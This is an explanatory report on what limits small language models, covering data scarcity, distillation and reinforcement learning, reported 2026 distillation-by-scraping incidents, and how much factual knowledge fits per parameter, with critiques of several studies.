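New text won't fill the gap soon. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold each year while web text grows by 3%, a rate at which the supply takes more than 20 years to double.

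A shortage of text holds back small models less than frontier models, because frontier models have a much smaller size penalty and much more compute to use up. Even if all 240 trillion tokens in the archive were as good as the filtered part, training a 4-billion-parameter model on them would lower its data penalty only from 0.023 to 0.011.

Some researchers doubt that the supply of unique text is the real limit. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that the number of training steps drives the loss down, and that developers can keep reusing a collection once it is good and varied enough. Kim and colleagues tested the limits of reuse by giving models only 200 million tokens and as much compute as they could use. With standard settings, models that repeated the text too often began to memorize it, their loss on new text rose, and a 1.4-billion-parameter model ended up worse than a 600-million-parameter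 one.

Two changes helped a great deal. The first was much stronger weight decay, a setting that keeps pulling parameters towards zero and so makes memorizing harder. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With that fixed, larger models always did better, and the loss followed

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

with N in billions. Even an infinitely large model would therefore stop at 3.43.

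The other change was to train several models separately and average their predictions. Three 300-million-parameter models combined this way were enough to get the loss below 3.43. The researchers estimate that, with both changes, they needed 5.17 times less text than the standard method to reach the same loss.

Running several models at once is impractical on a phone, but Kim and colleagues trained a single 300-million-parameter student on the combined output of eight models of the same size, and it kept 83% of the improvement. The student therefore did better than their formula predicts for a single, infinitely large model trained on the same text.

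The student's main problem was a lack of text, because it had more parameters than there were tokens. A phone model trained on thousands of tokens per parameter is instead short of parameters, so this result doesn't show a way around the ceiling for small models. Even if the 5.17-fold saving held at 36 trillion tokens, which no one has tested, it would raise the density of a 4-billion-parameter model only from 2.6 to about 3.1.

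The gain could be much larger in fields where good text is scarce. Kim and colleagues continued training an existing model on math and found that combining models, each trained for several passes over the same 4 billion tokens, beat ordinary training on all 73 billion tokens in the collection.

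## How much do small models owe to large ones?

Small models owe much of their reasoning ability to larger ones. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) notes that DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral all treat distillation as the standard way to train the smaller models in a family. A good teacher saves a lot of compute, but it doesn't seem to reduce the lowest loss a model of a given size can reach. Small models can also improve without a stronger teacher, at least on problems whose answers a program can check. If developers lost access to better teachers, progress would probably slow but not stop.

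### How a student learns from a teacher

In ordinary pretraining, a model learns only which token came next. Suppose a text reads "She poured herself a cup of tea." Training raises the probability of "tea" and lowers that of every other token, including "coffee", which would have fitted just as well. A teacher model might give "tea" 45%, "coffee" 40% and "gravel" almost nothing. A student model trained to match those probabilities learns from one sentence that "coffee" is a likely next word and "gravel" isn't. Learning this from the text alone would take many similar sentences.

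For each token, the student minimizes

−Σ p(a) log q(a)

The sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary, where p is the teacher's probability for that token and q is the student's. Ordinary training uses the same formula, but p is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers still disagree about why distillation works. The relative probabilities the teacher assigns to the wrong tokens may carry useful information, or its probabilities may just be a less noisy target than a single token.

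To train a student to match its teacher's probabilities, a developer needs the teacher's full output for every token, which outsiders generally can't get from a closed model. A developer can instead have the teacher write text and train the student on it as usual. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, used its large reasoning model R1 as a teacher. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), it fine-tuned several Qwen models on about 800,000 samples. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that the samples totaled only about 4 billion tokens. The Epoch AI report also states that DeepSeek used R1's token probabilities. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) instead describes plain training on R1's text, which fits DeepSeek's own account better.

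A student that has seen only its teacher's text may do badly after making a mistake of its own, because the teacher rarely makes the same mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the answers. At every point in an answer, the teacher computes how probable each possible next token is. Training then reduces

Σ q(a) log(q(a)/p(a))

This sum is large when the student gives a high probability to a token that the teacher rates as very unlikely.

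Reinforcement learning also uses the student's own attempts, but it typically gives one reward for a whole attempt. For a 10,000-token answer, the student learns only whether the result was right, while on-policy distillation gives it feedback on every token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses this argument to explain why distillation needs so much less training.

Qwen trained its small Qwen3 models on text from larger Qwen models, then used on-policy distillation. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says this took a tenth of the GPU-hours of the four-stage training used for the largest models. In figures that *The Hitchhiker's Guide* quotes from the report, distillation scored 74.4 on AIME 2024 after 1,800 GPU-hours, while reinforcement learning scored 67.6 after 17,920. Distillation also raised the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 64 attempts, so it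 did more than make the model reliable on problems it could already solve. These figures can't include the compute used to train the teacher, but Qwen was building its large models anyway.

### What a teacher adds in pretraining

Busbridge and colleagues, working at Apple, ran the most careful study of distillation in pretraining. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of web text. The students learned only from their teachers' probabilities. The researchers fitted each student's loss, L_S, with

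L_S = L_T + g × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the student's size and D is the number of tokens it trained on. A, B, α, β and γ are fitted constants. The factor g reflects how hard the teacher is to imitate:

g = L_T^(−c₀) × (1 + (L_T/(d₁L̃))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

Here L̃ is the loss the student would have reached with ordinary training on the same amount of text, and c₀, c₁, d₁ and f₁ are positive constants.

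When the teacher improves, its loss L_T falls, which lowers the first term of the student's loss but raises g. If the teacher is only slightly better than the student, the student usually gains. If the teacher is far ahead, the rise in g can outweigh the drop in the first term, so that a better teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. The teacher's size and training text affect the result only through its loss, so a small, heavily trained teacher can be as good as a large one.

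In experiments, distillation worked better than ordinary training when text or compute was limited. Given enough of both, ordinary training always caught up, and it needed less compute to do so when the student model was small. This is a bad sign for distilling phone-sized models, which may train on tens of trillions of tokens. The experiments stopped far short of that amount, but they suggest that distillation helps a small model reach its best performance sooner without improving that performance.

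The teacher also costs something to run. By the usual approximation, the total compute is

6N_S D_S + 2N_T D_S + 6N_T D_T

The subscripts S and T stand for student and teacher. The first term is the compute for training the student, the second for running the teacher on the student's text, and the third for training the teacher. A teacher three times the student's size therefore doubles the compute needed to train the student, even if the teacher already exists. With a 32-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student, running the teacher takes almost 2.7 times as much compute as training the student. Developers can reduce this compute by storing the teacher's output and reusing it for several students. But if a developer has to train a teacher for just one student, Busbridge and colleagues find that ordinary training is the better choice.

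Distillation during pretraining has worked well for several model families, including Google's Gemma and Apple's models, although at least one other team got worse results with it.

### Pruning and density

Developers can also make a small model by pruning a large one, which means removing the parts that seem to matter least. They usually then train what is left further, often with the original model as the teacher.

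Xiao and colleagues compared several compressed models with their originals when they developed the Densing Law. Meta made Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B by pruning and distilling Llama-3.1-8B, and Llama-3.1-minitron-4B comes from the same model. Google distilled Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B from Gemma-2-27B. Of these five compressed models, only Gemma-2-9B had a higher capability density than its original.

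If an 8-billion-parameter model has a density of 1.5, a 3-billion-parameter version needs an effective size of 4.5 billion to match that density. Most of the compressed models were less dense than their originals, so they lost capability faster than they lost parameters. Xiao and colleagues suspect that developers didn't train them long enough after compressing them.

That explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. Their comparison also can't show whether the compressed models were better than models of the same size trained from scratch, which is what a developer of small models needs to know. Because they left out post-trained models, the finding doesn't cover the kind of distillation that has improved reasoning the most.

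### Distillation against reinforcement learning

DeepSeek tested whether a mid-sized model could learn to reason as well by trial and error as it could from a teacher. It trained Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on math, coding and science problems, then compared the result with a version of the same model trained on text generated by the teacher, R1. The table shows the two models' scores from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), along with those of R1 and two smaller students.

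| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher (671 billion in total) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| 32 billion, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| 32 billion, reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| 7 billion, distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| 1.5 billion, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

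The distilled 32-billion-parameter model beat the model trained by reinforcement learning on every test. The distilled 7-billion-parameter model also beat that larger model on the two math tests, but lost to it on science and programming.

Later comparisons make the advantage look smaller. Mistral, a French developer, ran a similar test on a 24-billion-parameter model, and distillation won by less than 2 points on average (60.7 to 58.9), compared with 13 points in DeepSeek's test. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the opposite result. A distilled Qwen2.5-32B averaged 91.4%, while DAPO-Qwen2.5-32B, which other researchers had trained from the same base model using a better form of reinforcement learning, averaged 93.6%. Another model trained by reinforcement learning averaged 85.1%, probably because the problems it trained on were too easy.

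The scores in that comparison are close to the maximum, so a 2-point lead doesn't prove much. But together with Mistral's result, it suggests that part of the large gap in DeepSeek's test came from weak reinforcement learning. The evidence for the cost advantage is stronger.

### Can a teacher be too strong?

The capacity gap may also affect reasoning. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten student models on solutions to 7,500 math problems and averaged their scores on five math tests. One experiment compared training on long solutions, which had a lot of checking and backtracking, with training on short ones. The other compared solutions from a 72-billion-parameter teacher with solutions from a 3-billion-parameter one. These are the results for some of the Qwen2.5 students.

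| Student's parameters | Long solutions | Short solutions | 72-billion teacher | 3-billion teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters learned more from short solutions, while larger students learned more from long ones. The evidence on the teacher's size is weaker, since only the smallest of these students did clearly worse with the large teacher. For the 1.5-billion-parameter student, the difference was 0.8 points, about what one extra AIME problem would add to the average.

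Training the 3-billion-parameter student on a mixture of one long solution to every four short ones removed the problem. Its score rose to 45.9, higher than with either kind alone. Li and colleagues also found that a small model specialized in math had less trouble with long solutions than a general model of the same size. They suspect that small models have this trouble partly because they lack knowledge of the subject.

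More training examples may also help. DeepSeek trained its students on about 800,000 samples, and its 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 28.9 on AIME 2024. Neither of the 3-billion-parameter models in Li and colleagues' main comparison scored above 10 on that test, though DeepSeek's student also started from a different base model.

On-policy distillation is another possible remedy, since the student doesn't have to imitate long texts that are very unlike its own. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a variant of this method with an 8-billion-parameter teacher raised the AIME 2024 score of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 10 to above 41 in 150 training updates. Reinforcement learning alone reached about 25 after 150 updates and 35 after 240.

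A 0.6-billion-parameter model trained with the same variant to solve logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers outperformed its 8-billion-parameter teacher. With standard on-policy distillation, training on these puzzles collapsed partway through, and the student never matched the teacher. These results are narrow because both teachers had already been trained on the specific task.

### What happens if better teachers stop coming?

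If small models get much of their ability from large ones, their future progress also depends on whether large models keep improving and whether developers can learn from them.

If large models stopped improving, small models could keep learning from them for roughly as long as they now lag behind the frontier. At the recent pace, that would be 6 to 12 months for models that fit on a gaming graphics card. Phone-sized models are further behind, but they may be too small to learn everything large models can do. The 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 has about 1% of R1's total parameters. It scores within 5 points of R1 on MATH-500 but trails it by 22 points on GPQA Diamond.

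Companies that train their own large models depend less on access to other companies' models. The Qwen team used its own large models to teach its small ones, and Google did the same for Gemma 3. Independent developers have to rely on open models or on text generated by closed ones.

#### Restrictions in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect model outputs. Anthropic competes with these developers and supports limits on chip exports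 to China, so it has an interest in attributing their progress to copying.

Anthropic responded by building systems that look for signs of distillation in its traffic and sharing its findings with other AI companies and cloud providers. It also tightened identity checks for the types of account that distillers most often exploit. It is working on changes that would make Claude's output less useful as training data without making it worse for customers.

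Restrictions like these would have to block almost all data collection to prevent distillation entirely. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. If Anthropic had blocked 95% of that, MiniMax would still have had more text than DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1.

The reasoning tokens may be easier to protect. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that a frontier model's output is very hard to train on without them. He says developers get them by working around the service's intended use. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers for reinforcement learning. If frontier companies can block both, outsiders will get much less from each exchange.

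Restrictions also affect developers who follow the rules. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, argues that American developers of open models have no lawful way to learn from the best American models. It proposes that frontier companies sell training rights to approved developers, perhaps for models that are no longer the newest. Developers of small models would then get teacher models later, but more dependably.

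#### Can followers keep up?

In an April 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho asks whether developers with a tenth of the frontier companies' compute can keep up with them. He considers three ways they might: finding better methods first, copying the frontier companies' methods, and training on the output of those companies' models. He doubts that the first two favor the smaller developers, because companies with more compute can run more experiments and can copy ideas too.

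Ho thinks distillation helps followers more, though he calls the evidence patchy. On GPQA Diamond, models distilled from R1 matched models that had used several times as much pretraining compute, and on MATH the savings were far larger. But savings on a single test may exaggerate the overall benefit. As a broader example, he cites OLMo 3, an open model that beat others of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of how it was trained, so he treats that sixfold saving as an upper limit on distillation's contribution. He concludes that distillation probably reduces the compute needed severalfold, but not tenfold.

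The essay is about companies with little compute, but some of its points also apply to small models. Ho would be surprised if a distilled model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities. He also notes that OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse on tasks that require recalling a lot of knowledge. Frontier companies could keep their best models to themselves or a few chosen customers, which would cut off followers much more effectively than looking for fraudulent accounts.

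Open models are a partial backup for closed teachers. The best are a few months behind the frontier, or 8 points on Epoch AI's index, so if closed models became completely inaccessible, a developer could switch to an open teacher and at first lose only a few months of progress. Anyone can run open models, so developers can also use their full probabilities for on-policy distillation, which isn't normally possible with closed models.

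The loss could grow, however, if open models depend on text from closed ones. Anthropic claims that its Chinese competitors' progress relies significantly on such text. Lambert, in his newsletter Interconnects AI, argues that people pay too much attention to distillation. He points out that trailing companies also buy training tasks and data, often at a steep discount after the leading American companies have used them. Outsiders can't easily settle the question because developers rarely disclose what they trained on.

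### Improving without a stronger teacher

Several methods that became common in 2026 don't need a larger teacher. Hugging Face describes how developers of frontier models now train copies of one model with reinforcement learning, each in a single field such as math or coding. They then use on-policy distillation to combine the specialists' skills in one model of the same size. DeepSeek-V4 was built this way, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten specialist teachers.

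A model can be its own teacher. Cursor, which makes programming tools, puts a hint about the desired behavior into the context of its Composer 2.5 model, then trains the model to behave that way without the hint. Kim and colleagues found that a student could improve during pretraining by learning from eight models of its own size.

A model can also learn from teachers weaker than itself. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a pair of 4-billion-parameter models to help train a stronger one, and each training step takes only 20% longer than in ordinary on-policy distillation.

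Most of these examples involve large models. The specialists get their new skills from reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check the answers and is less dependable in small models. DeepSeek first tried it on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, but neither made meaningful progress on AIME, and both began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer.

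But DeepSeek succeeded with another small model, Qwen2-Math-7B. After about 10,000 training steps, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. Qwen released the base model in August 2024, before any reasoning model was public, so it couldn't have picked up long reasoning from one. AIME 2025 took place after that release, so the model can't have memorized the answers in pretraining.

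These scores are far below the 55.5% that DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter student scored on AIME 2024, but they show that a small model can learn to reason better without a teacher. Qwen2-Math-7B specializes in math, which may be why it improved when DeepSeek's earlier 7-billion-parameter model didn't. That would fit Li and colleagues' suspicion that small models struggle to learn reasoning when they don't know enough about the subject.

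## How much factual knowledge can a small model hold?

Under ideal laboratory conditions, a language model stores about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a phone-sized model with 4 billion parameters could hold about 1 GB of facts. Released models probably hold much less. Today's open models recall obscure facts hardly better than 2023 models of the same size, even though scores on reasoning tests have risen quickly. Recall may still improve, because it depends on how often the training text states each fact as well as on the model's size.

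### Why a model has to store facts

A model that has never seen 17 × 24 can work out the answer because the rules of multiplication cover every pair of numbers, but no rule gives the year a particular bridge opened.

A model can use general knowledge to narrow down the answer to a factual question, but only so far. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) gives the example of a university's founding year, somewhere between 1500 and 2025. Picking one of these roughly 500 years takes log₂(500), or about 9 bits, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. Knowing that most universities are fairly recent might reduce this by a bit or two, but the model has to store the rest in its parameters.

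Skills differ from facts because a model can use one procedure to answer millions of questions, and a better training method may fit that procedure into fewer parameters. But storing a million unrelated founding years takes up to 9 million bits, whatever the training method.

### How many bits fit in a parameter

It is hard to measure how much a released model knows, because nobody knows how many bits of fact its training text contained. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by generating up to 20 million fictional people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and pronoun. These details can be combined in about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ ways, so they amount to about 47.6 bits of information per person, not counting the name.

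The researchers turned the details into short biographies with varied wording and trained GPT-2-style models on nothing else. They then calculated how many bits each model had learned per parameter:

R = [N log₂(N₀/e^p₁) + N log₂(S₀/e^p₂)] / P

N is the number of people, P the number of parameters, N₀ the number of possible names (160 million) and S₀ the number of possible combinations of details. p₁ and p₂ are the model's losses on the names and on the details. If the model knows every detail, p₂ is 0 and each person's details add the full 47.6 bits. If it can only guess, p₂ is ln S₀ and the details add nothing. Writing grammatical sentences does not add to the total.

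When the training text stated each fact 1,000 times, models with 1 million to 500 million parameters peaked at just over 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. Model depth, model width and the length of the facts made little difference. Models learned nearly all of the dataset when holding it required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter.

The models could also use what they had stored. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned them to answer questions about half of the people, then tested them on the other half. Most models answered about as accurately as they completed the original biographies. This depended on the varied wording of the biographies. In earlier work by the same researchers, a model trained on a single fixed version of each biography could recite it but answer almost no questions about it.

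### What lowers the figure

Two bits per parameter is a best case, at which a 4-billion-parameter model holds 8 billion bits, or 1 GB. The table shows what Allen-Zhu and Li found under other conditions and what each result would mean for a model of that size.

| Training and storage | Bits of fact per parameter | Facts in a 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Each fact stated 1,000 times | 2 | 1 GB |
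| The same, with parameters rounded to 8 bits | 2 | 1 GB |
| The same, with parameters rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 | 0.35 GB |
| Each fact stated 100 times | 1 | 0.5 GB |
| 100 times, mixed with junk text | about 0.05 | 0.025 GB |
| 100 times, mixed with junk, useful text marked | about 0.5 | 0.25 GB |

The last column is an extrapolation, since the largest model in the main experiments had only half a billion parameters.

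The 4-bit result matters most for phones, which usually run models at about that precision. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the models after training with a standard software package, and they suggest that developers may need to include the rounding in training to avoid the loss. Models that store knowledge further below their capacity than these may also lose less.

The junk text, which made up seven-eighths of the training tokens, consisted of biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared only once. The models learned almost nothing about these people, and they learned 20 times less about the people in the useful text than they did without the junk. Much longer training recovered most of this loss. When each useful fact appeared 1,000 times, the models stored about 0.8 bits per parameter despite the junk. Junk text that repeated a few facts many times did no harm.

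Allen-Zhu and Li also found that putting a special token at the start of every useful biography reduced the loss in stored knowledge from 20-fold to twofold, although they didn't tell the models what the token meant. In real training data, the name of the source website could serve as this token.

Mixture-of-experts models stored facts almost as efficiently as dense ones. A version with 32 experts used under 9% of its parameters for each token, yet dense models stored only 1.3 times as much per total parameter. Factual capacity therefore depends on the total number of parameters, which also determines how much of a phone's memory the model takes up.

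A gigabyte of facts would cover the details of about 168 million of the fictional people. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together, some 20.5 billion words, contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. If so, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold all of it, and a 4-billion-parameter model more than half. But they didn't measure the knowledge in those texts, so this is only a rough guess.

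### A higher figure from random strings

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained GPT-style models on strings of random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. If a dataset has n tokens, each picked from V possibilities, it contains n log₂ V bits. The amount a model has memorized is

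M = n log₂ V − L

where L is the model's total loss on the dataset, measured in bits. L is also the length of the shortest message that would let someone with a copy of the model reconstruct the data. As the researchers made the dataset larger, M rose and then leveled off. They took that plateau as the model's capacity.

Models with 80,000 to 7 million parameters stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter when trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 when trained with 32-bit numbers. Doubling the precision increased storage by only about 9%.

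The two figures probably differ because the studies count different things. Morris and colleagues count everything a model memorizes. Allen-Zhu and Li count only names and details, although their models also had to learn how biographies are written and how to find the right detail wherever it appeared. Varied wording can't explain the whole gap, because Allen-Zhu and Li also got about 2 bits with only one sentence pattern. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) describes the two methods as complementary.

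Neither number applies to every model and task. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), very small transformers stored only about 0.8 bits per parameter in an experiment that followed the method of Morris and colleagues but used random labels. The figure of 2 bits is more relevant to facts that users want to ask about, because it comes from a test in which models had to answer questions.

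### What released models know

Li tested whether released models have become better at storing facts. He put together 1,400 short questions in seven tiers of obscurity, with 200 in each. An easy one asks who composed the ballet *Giselle*, and a harder one asks when a particular Taiwanese university was founded. Most of the hardest questions come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, or ask about the work of little-known computer scientists.

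He sorted the questions with six models of increasing size, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question went into the third tier, for example, if the third model answered it correctly and the second one didn't. Questions that none of the six could answer went into the seventh tier.

Size predicted the scores of open models very well. Across 93 models ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted scores better than active parameters did, as the experiments with invented biographies would suggest.

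To look for progress over time, Li fitted the scores of 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 with

A = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀ N + β₂ t

A is the share of correct answers, from 0 to 1, N is the number of parameters and t is the release date in months. The coefficient β₂ is the monthly gain for models of a fixed size. If capability density doubles every 3.5 months, waiting that long should help as much as doubling a model's size, so β₂ should be

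β₁ × log₁₀(2) / 3.5

With β₁ at 0.149, the predicted gain is about 0.0129 a month, or 15 percentage points a year. The measured gain was 0.0013 a month, a tenth of the prediction and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Li's 95% interval runs from −0.0004 to 0.0033, so some slow progress is still possible. At the top of that range, the number of parameters needed for a given score would halve about every 14 months, compared with every five to seven months on broad academic exams.

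Li also made the same kind of estimate for four well-known tests, using scores that developers had published.

| Test | What it mainly covers | Open models | Gain at fixed size (points a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder academic exams | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | Academic exams | 30 | 0.58 |
| Li's questions | Obscure facts | 93 | 0.09 |
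| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 |

The figure for Li's own questions is 0.09 points here, slightly lower than the 0.13 in the main analysis, because the set of models is a little different.

Scores have risen faster on tests that depend more on reasoning. The exact rates are less reliable than this order, because contamination may have inflated some of the published scores and the best models have little room left to improve on MMLU. The SimpleQA result covers only ten models, so it would be weak evidence on its own.

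Reasoning before answering improves recall slightly. Across 30 pairs of models with and without reasoning, the average gain on Li's questions was 2.3 points. The gain was largest on moderately obscure questions, and there was none in the hardest tier. Reasoning may help a model retrieve a fact it has stored, but it can't supply a missing one.

### Does the flat trend hold up?

Li's paper needs more checking than most. He says that his AI agent and Claude Code generated the paper, code and questions in about four days, and that nobody reviewed them before he posted them. Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan checked the paper in *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and found two serious faults in the first version.

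One problem was in the scoring. Li took off a point for every wrong answer, which could push a model's score for a tier below zero. According to the paper, he left negative scores alone, but his code raised them to zero. This helped small models most, because they guess a lot. When negative scores were left alone, the average for models under 1 billion parameters fell from about 0.05 to −0.39, while the average for models above 500 billion fell only from 0.57 to 0.51.

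The other fault was in the questions, and Sturgeon and Chan flagged 131 of the 1,400 (9.4%) as ambiguous or wrong. One asks which country Cape Simpson is in, and the expected answer is "Greenland", but Alaska and Antarctica also have a Cape Simpson. About a quarter of the questions on computer scientists had names that matched more than one established researcher.

These faults undermine Li's estimates of the size of closed models, which depend heavily on the exact slope of the line, but they don't affect the trend over time. Sturgeon and Chan repeated the trend analysis with separate baselines for each developer and each model family, without reasoning models, without the models that Li had used to sort the questions, and with both ways of scoring. The monthly change always stayed within 0.004 of zero, far below what the Densing Law predicts.

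Li's revision also removes the possible objection that newer models may score lower because they more often decline to answer when unsure, not because they know less, which could hide real progress. The first version penalized wrong answers, which rewarded declining when unsure, and Li found a change of −0.0010 a month. In the revised version, he dropped the penalty and removed 89 questions, and the change was 0.0013 a month. Neither result differs clearly from zero.

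Li says the flat trend falsifies the Densing Law. Sturgeon and Chan think he shows only that the law fails on his own questions, since Xiao and colleagues never meant it to cover recall of obscure facts. This seems right, and Li himself accepts that skills have been taking up fewer parameters.

### Does knowledge stop growing with size?

*Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (Marín, 2025) reports that going beyond 1 or 2 billion parameters brought almost no improvement on tasks that depend on knowledge. If small models held about as many facts as large ones, as the paper comes close to claiming, a limit on storage would hardly matter.

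His evidence is weak. He tested two older families of models, OPT and Pythia, with between 70 million and 30 billion parameters, and measured knowledge with 250 math questions from MMLU. All the models got about 20% right, when guessing would give 25%. Scores below chance can't show whether the larger models know more. College algebra is also a strange way to measure factual knowledge. In another experiment in the same paper, two of the OPT models scored 50% and 44% on MMLU, which would fit a sample of only 16 questions.

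Marín ran the experiments in January 2024. He limits the claim to the families he tested and says it may not apply to others, such as Llama or Mistral.

Larger studies of newer models contradict the general claim. In Li's third tier, models under 1 billion parameters got almost nothing right, while the best large open models reached 97%. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with scholarly references in *Predictable Confabulations*. They asked 38 models to list ten references on each of 24 topics, then used an automated system to check whether each reference existed and had the right details.

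For 16 dense models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, they fitted the quality of the references with

Q = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a stand-in for how often the topic appears in training text. σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and α, β and γ are fitted constants. Model size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation in quality, and size alone explained 74 to 94% within individual model families. Qwen3-8B, one of the smaller models, scored 0.054 out of 1.

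### How close are models to the limit?

Models are trained on far more text than they can memorize. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Llama 3 8B can store about 29 billion bits. Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits of capacity per token. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorize specific passages until they reach capacity, then memorize less and rely more on general patterns.

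Today's models may hold fewer useful facts than they have room for. Li used six models to sort his questions, including a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and by design the third tier and above contain only questions that the Qwen model failed. Hundreds of these are about universities, museums, bridges and other subjects with Wikipedia pages. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model of this size could hold all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks. If they are right, the Qwen model either stores much less than 2 bits per parameter or has filled the space with other things.

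Two things plausibly limit how many facts a small model can hold. Smith and colleagues suggest that models may use roughly half of their parameters for things other than facts, although they based this estimate on assumed values they couldn't check. Many facts also appear too rarely in ordinary text for a model to store them efficiently, and they are mixed with a lot of junk.

#### Why repetition matters

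Smith and colleagues offer an explanation for why rare facts get lost. A model tries to store more facts than it has independent directions in which to represent them, so the facts overlap and interfere with one another. A model can recall fact i only if its signal is stronger than the interference:

s(fᵢ) > 1/√n

Here fᵢ is how often the fact appears in training, s is a function that increases with fᵢ, and n is the number of directions available, which grows with the size of the model. A larger model can recall rarer facts because it has less interference, but a small one can recall the same facts if its training text repeats them more often. The data fit this account, but Smith and colleagues say other explanations could also fit the data.

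A model seems to need repeated exposure to each fact, even when the subject is well known. Articles about a famous bridge repeat its name, for example, but few mention when it opened. In Li's study, models gave the right name for well-known places and institutions 73% of the time, but the right year only 47% of the time. For obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%.

Developers can have a language model restate chosen facts in many ways to produce training data. Allen-Zhu and Li found that training on such rewrites doesn't reduce the number of facts a model can hold.

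The main requirement for filling a model with facts is a large amount of training text. A biography in the paper's dataset has about 54 words, or 76 tokens. Filling a 4-billion-parameter model to 2 bits per parameter would take 168 million biographies stated 1,000 times each, or about 13 trillion tokens. Filling it to half that capacity would take half as many biographies stated 100 times each, or about 0.6 trillion tokens, a twentieth as much text. These figures assume the model trains only on biographies, but a real model also needs text that teaches it to reason and write.

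#### Is there room for gains?

Small models' recall of the facts Li tested has not improved since 2023, even though developers have filtered and rewritten the training text more and more carefully. This is the best argument against expecting better training text to make room for many more facts. If skills now need fewer parameters, developers could have used the spare ones for facts, but there is little sign that they did.

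Developers may not have tried to improve small models' recall of obscure facts. Few users of a phone assistant will ask when a minor museum opened, and text chosen to improve exam scores won't mention it often. Li's questions can't show whether models have improved on the facts that developers care about, such as those in medicine or law. Finding out would require a similar test of common professional knowledge, using models of the same size from different years.

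Better selection would help specialized models most. A developer could fill a 4-billion-parameter medical model with facts about drugs and diseases and leave out sports results and minor bridges. Users of a general assistant may ask about anything, so its developer can leave out much less. At the same 2 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model has room for 250 times as many facts as a 4-billion-parameter one, and a small general assistant would have to look most of those up.

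## Can a small model reason as well as a large one?

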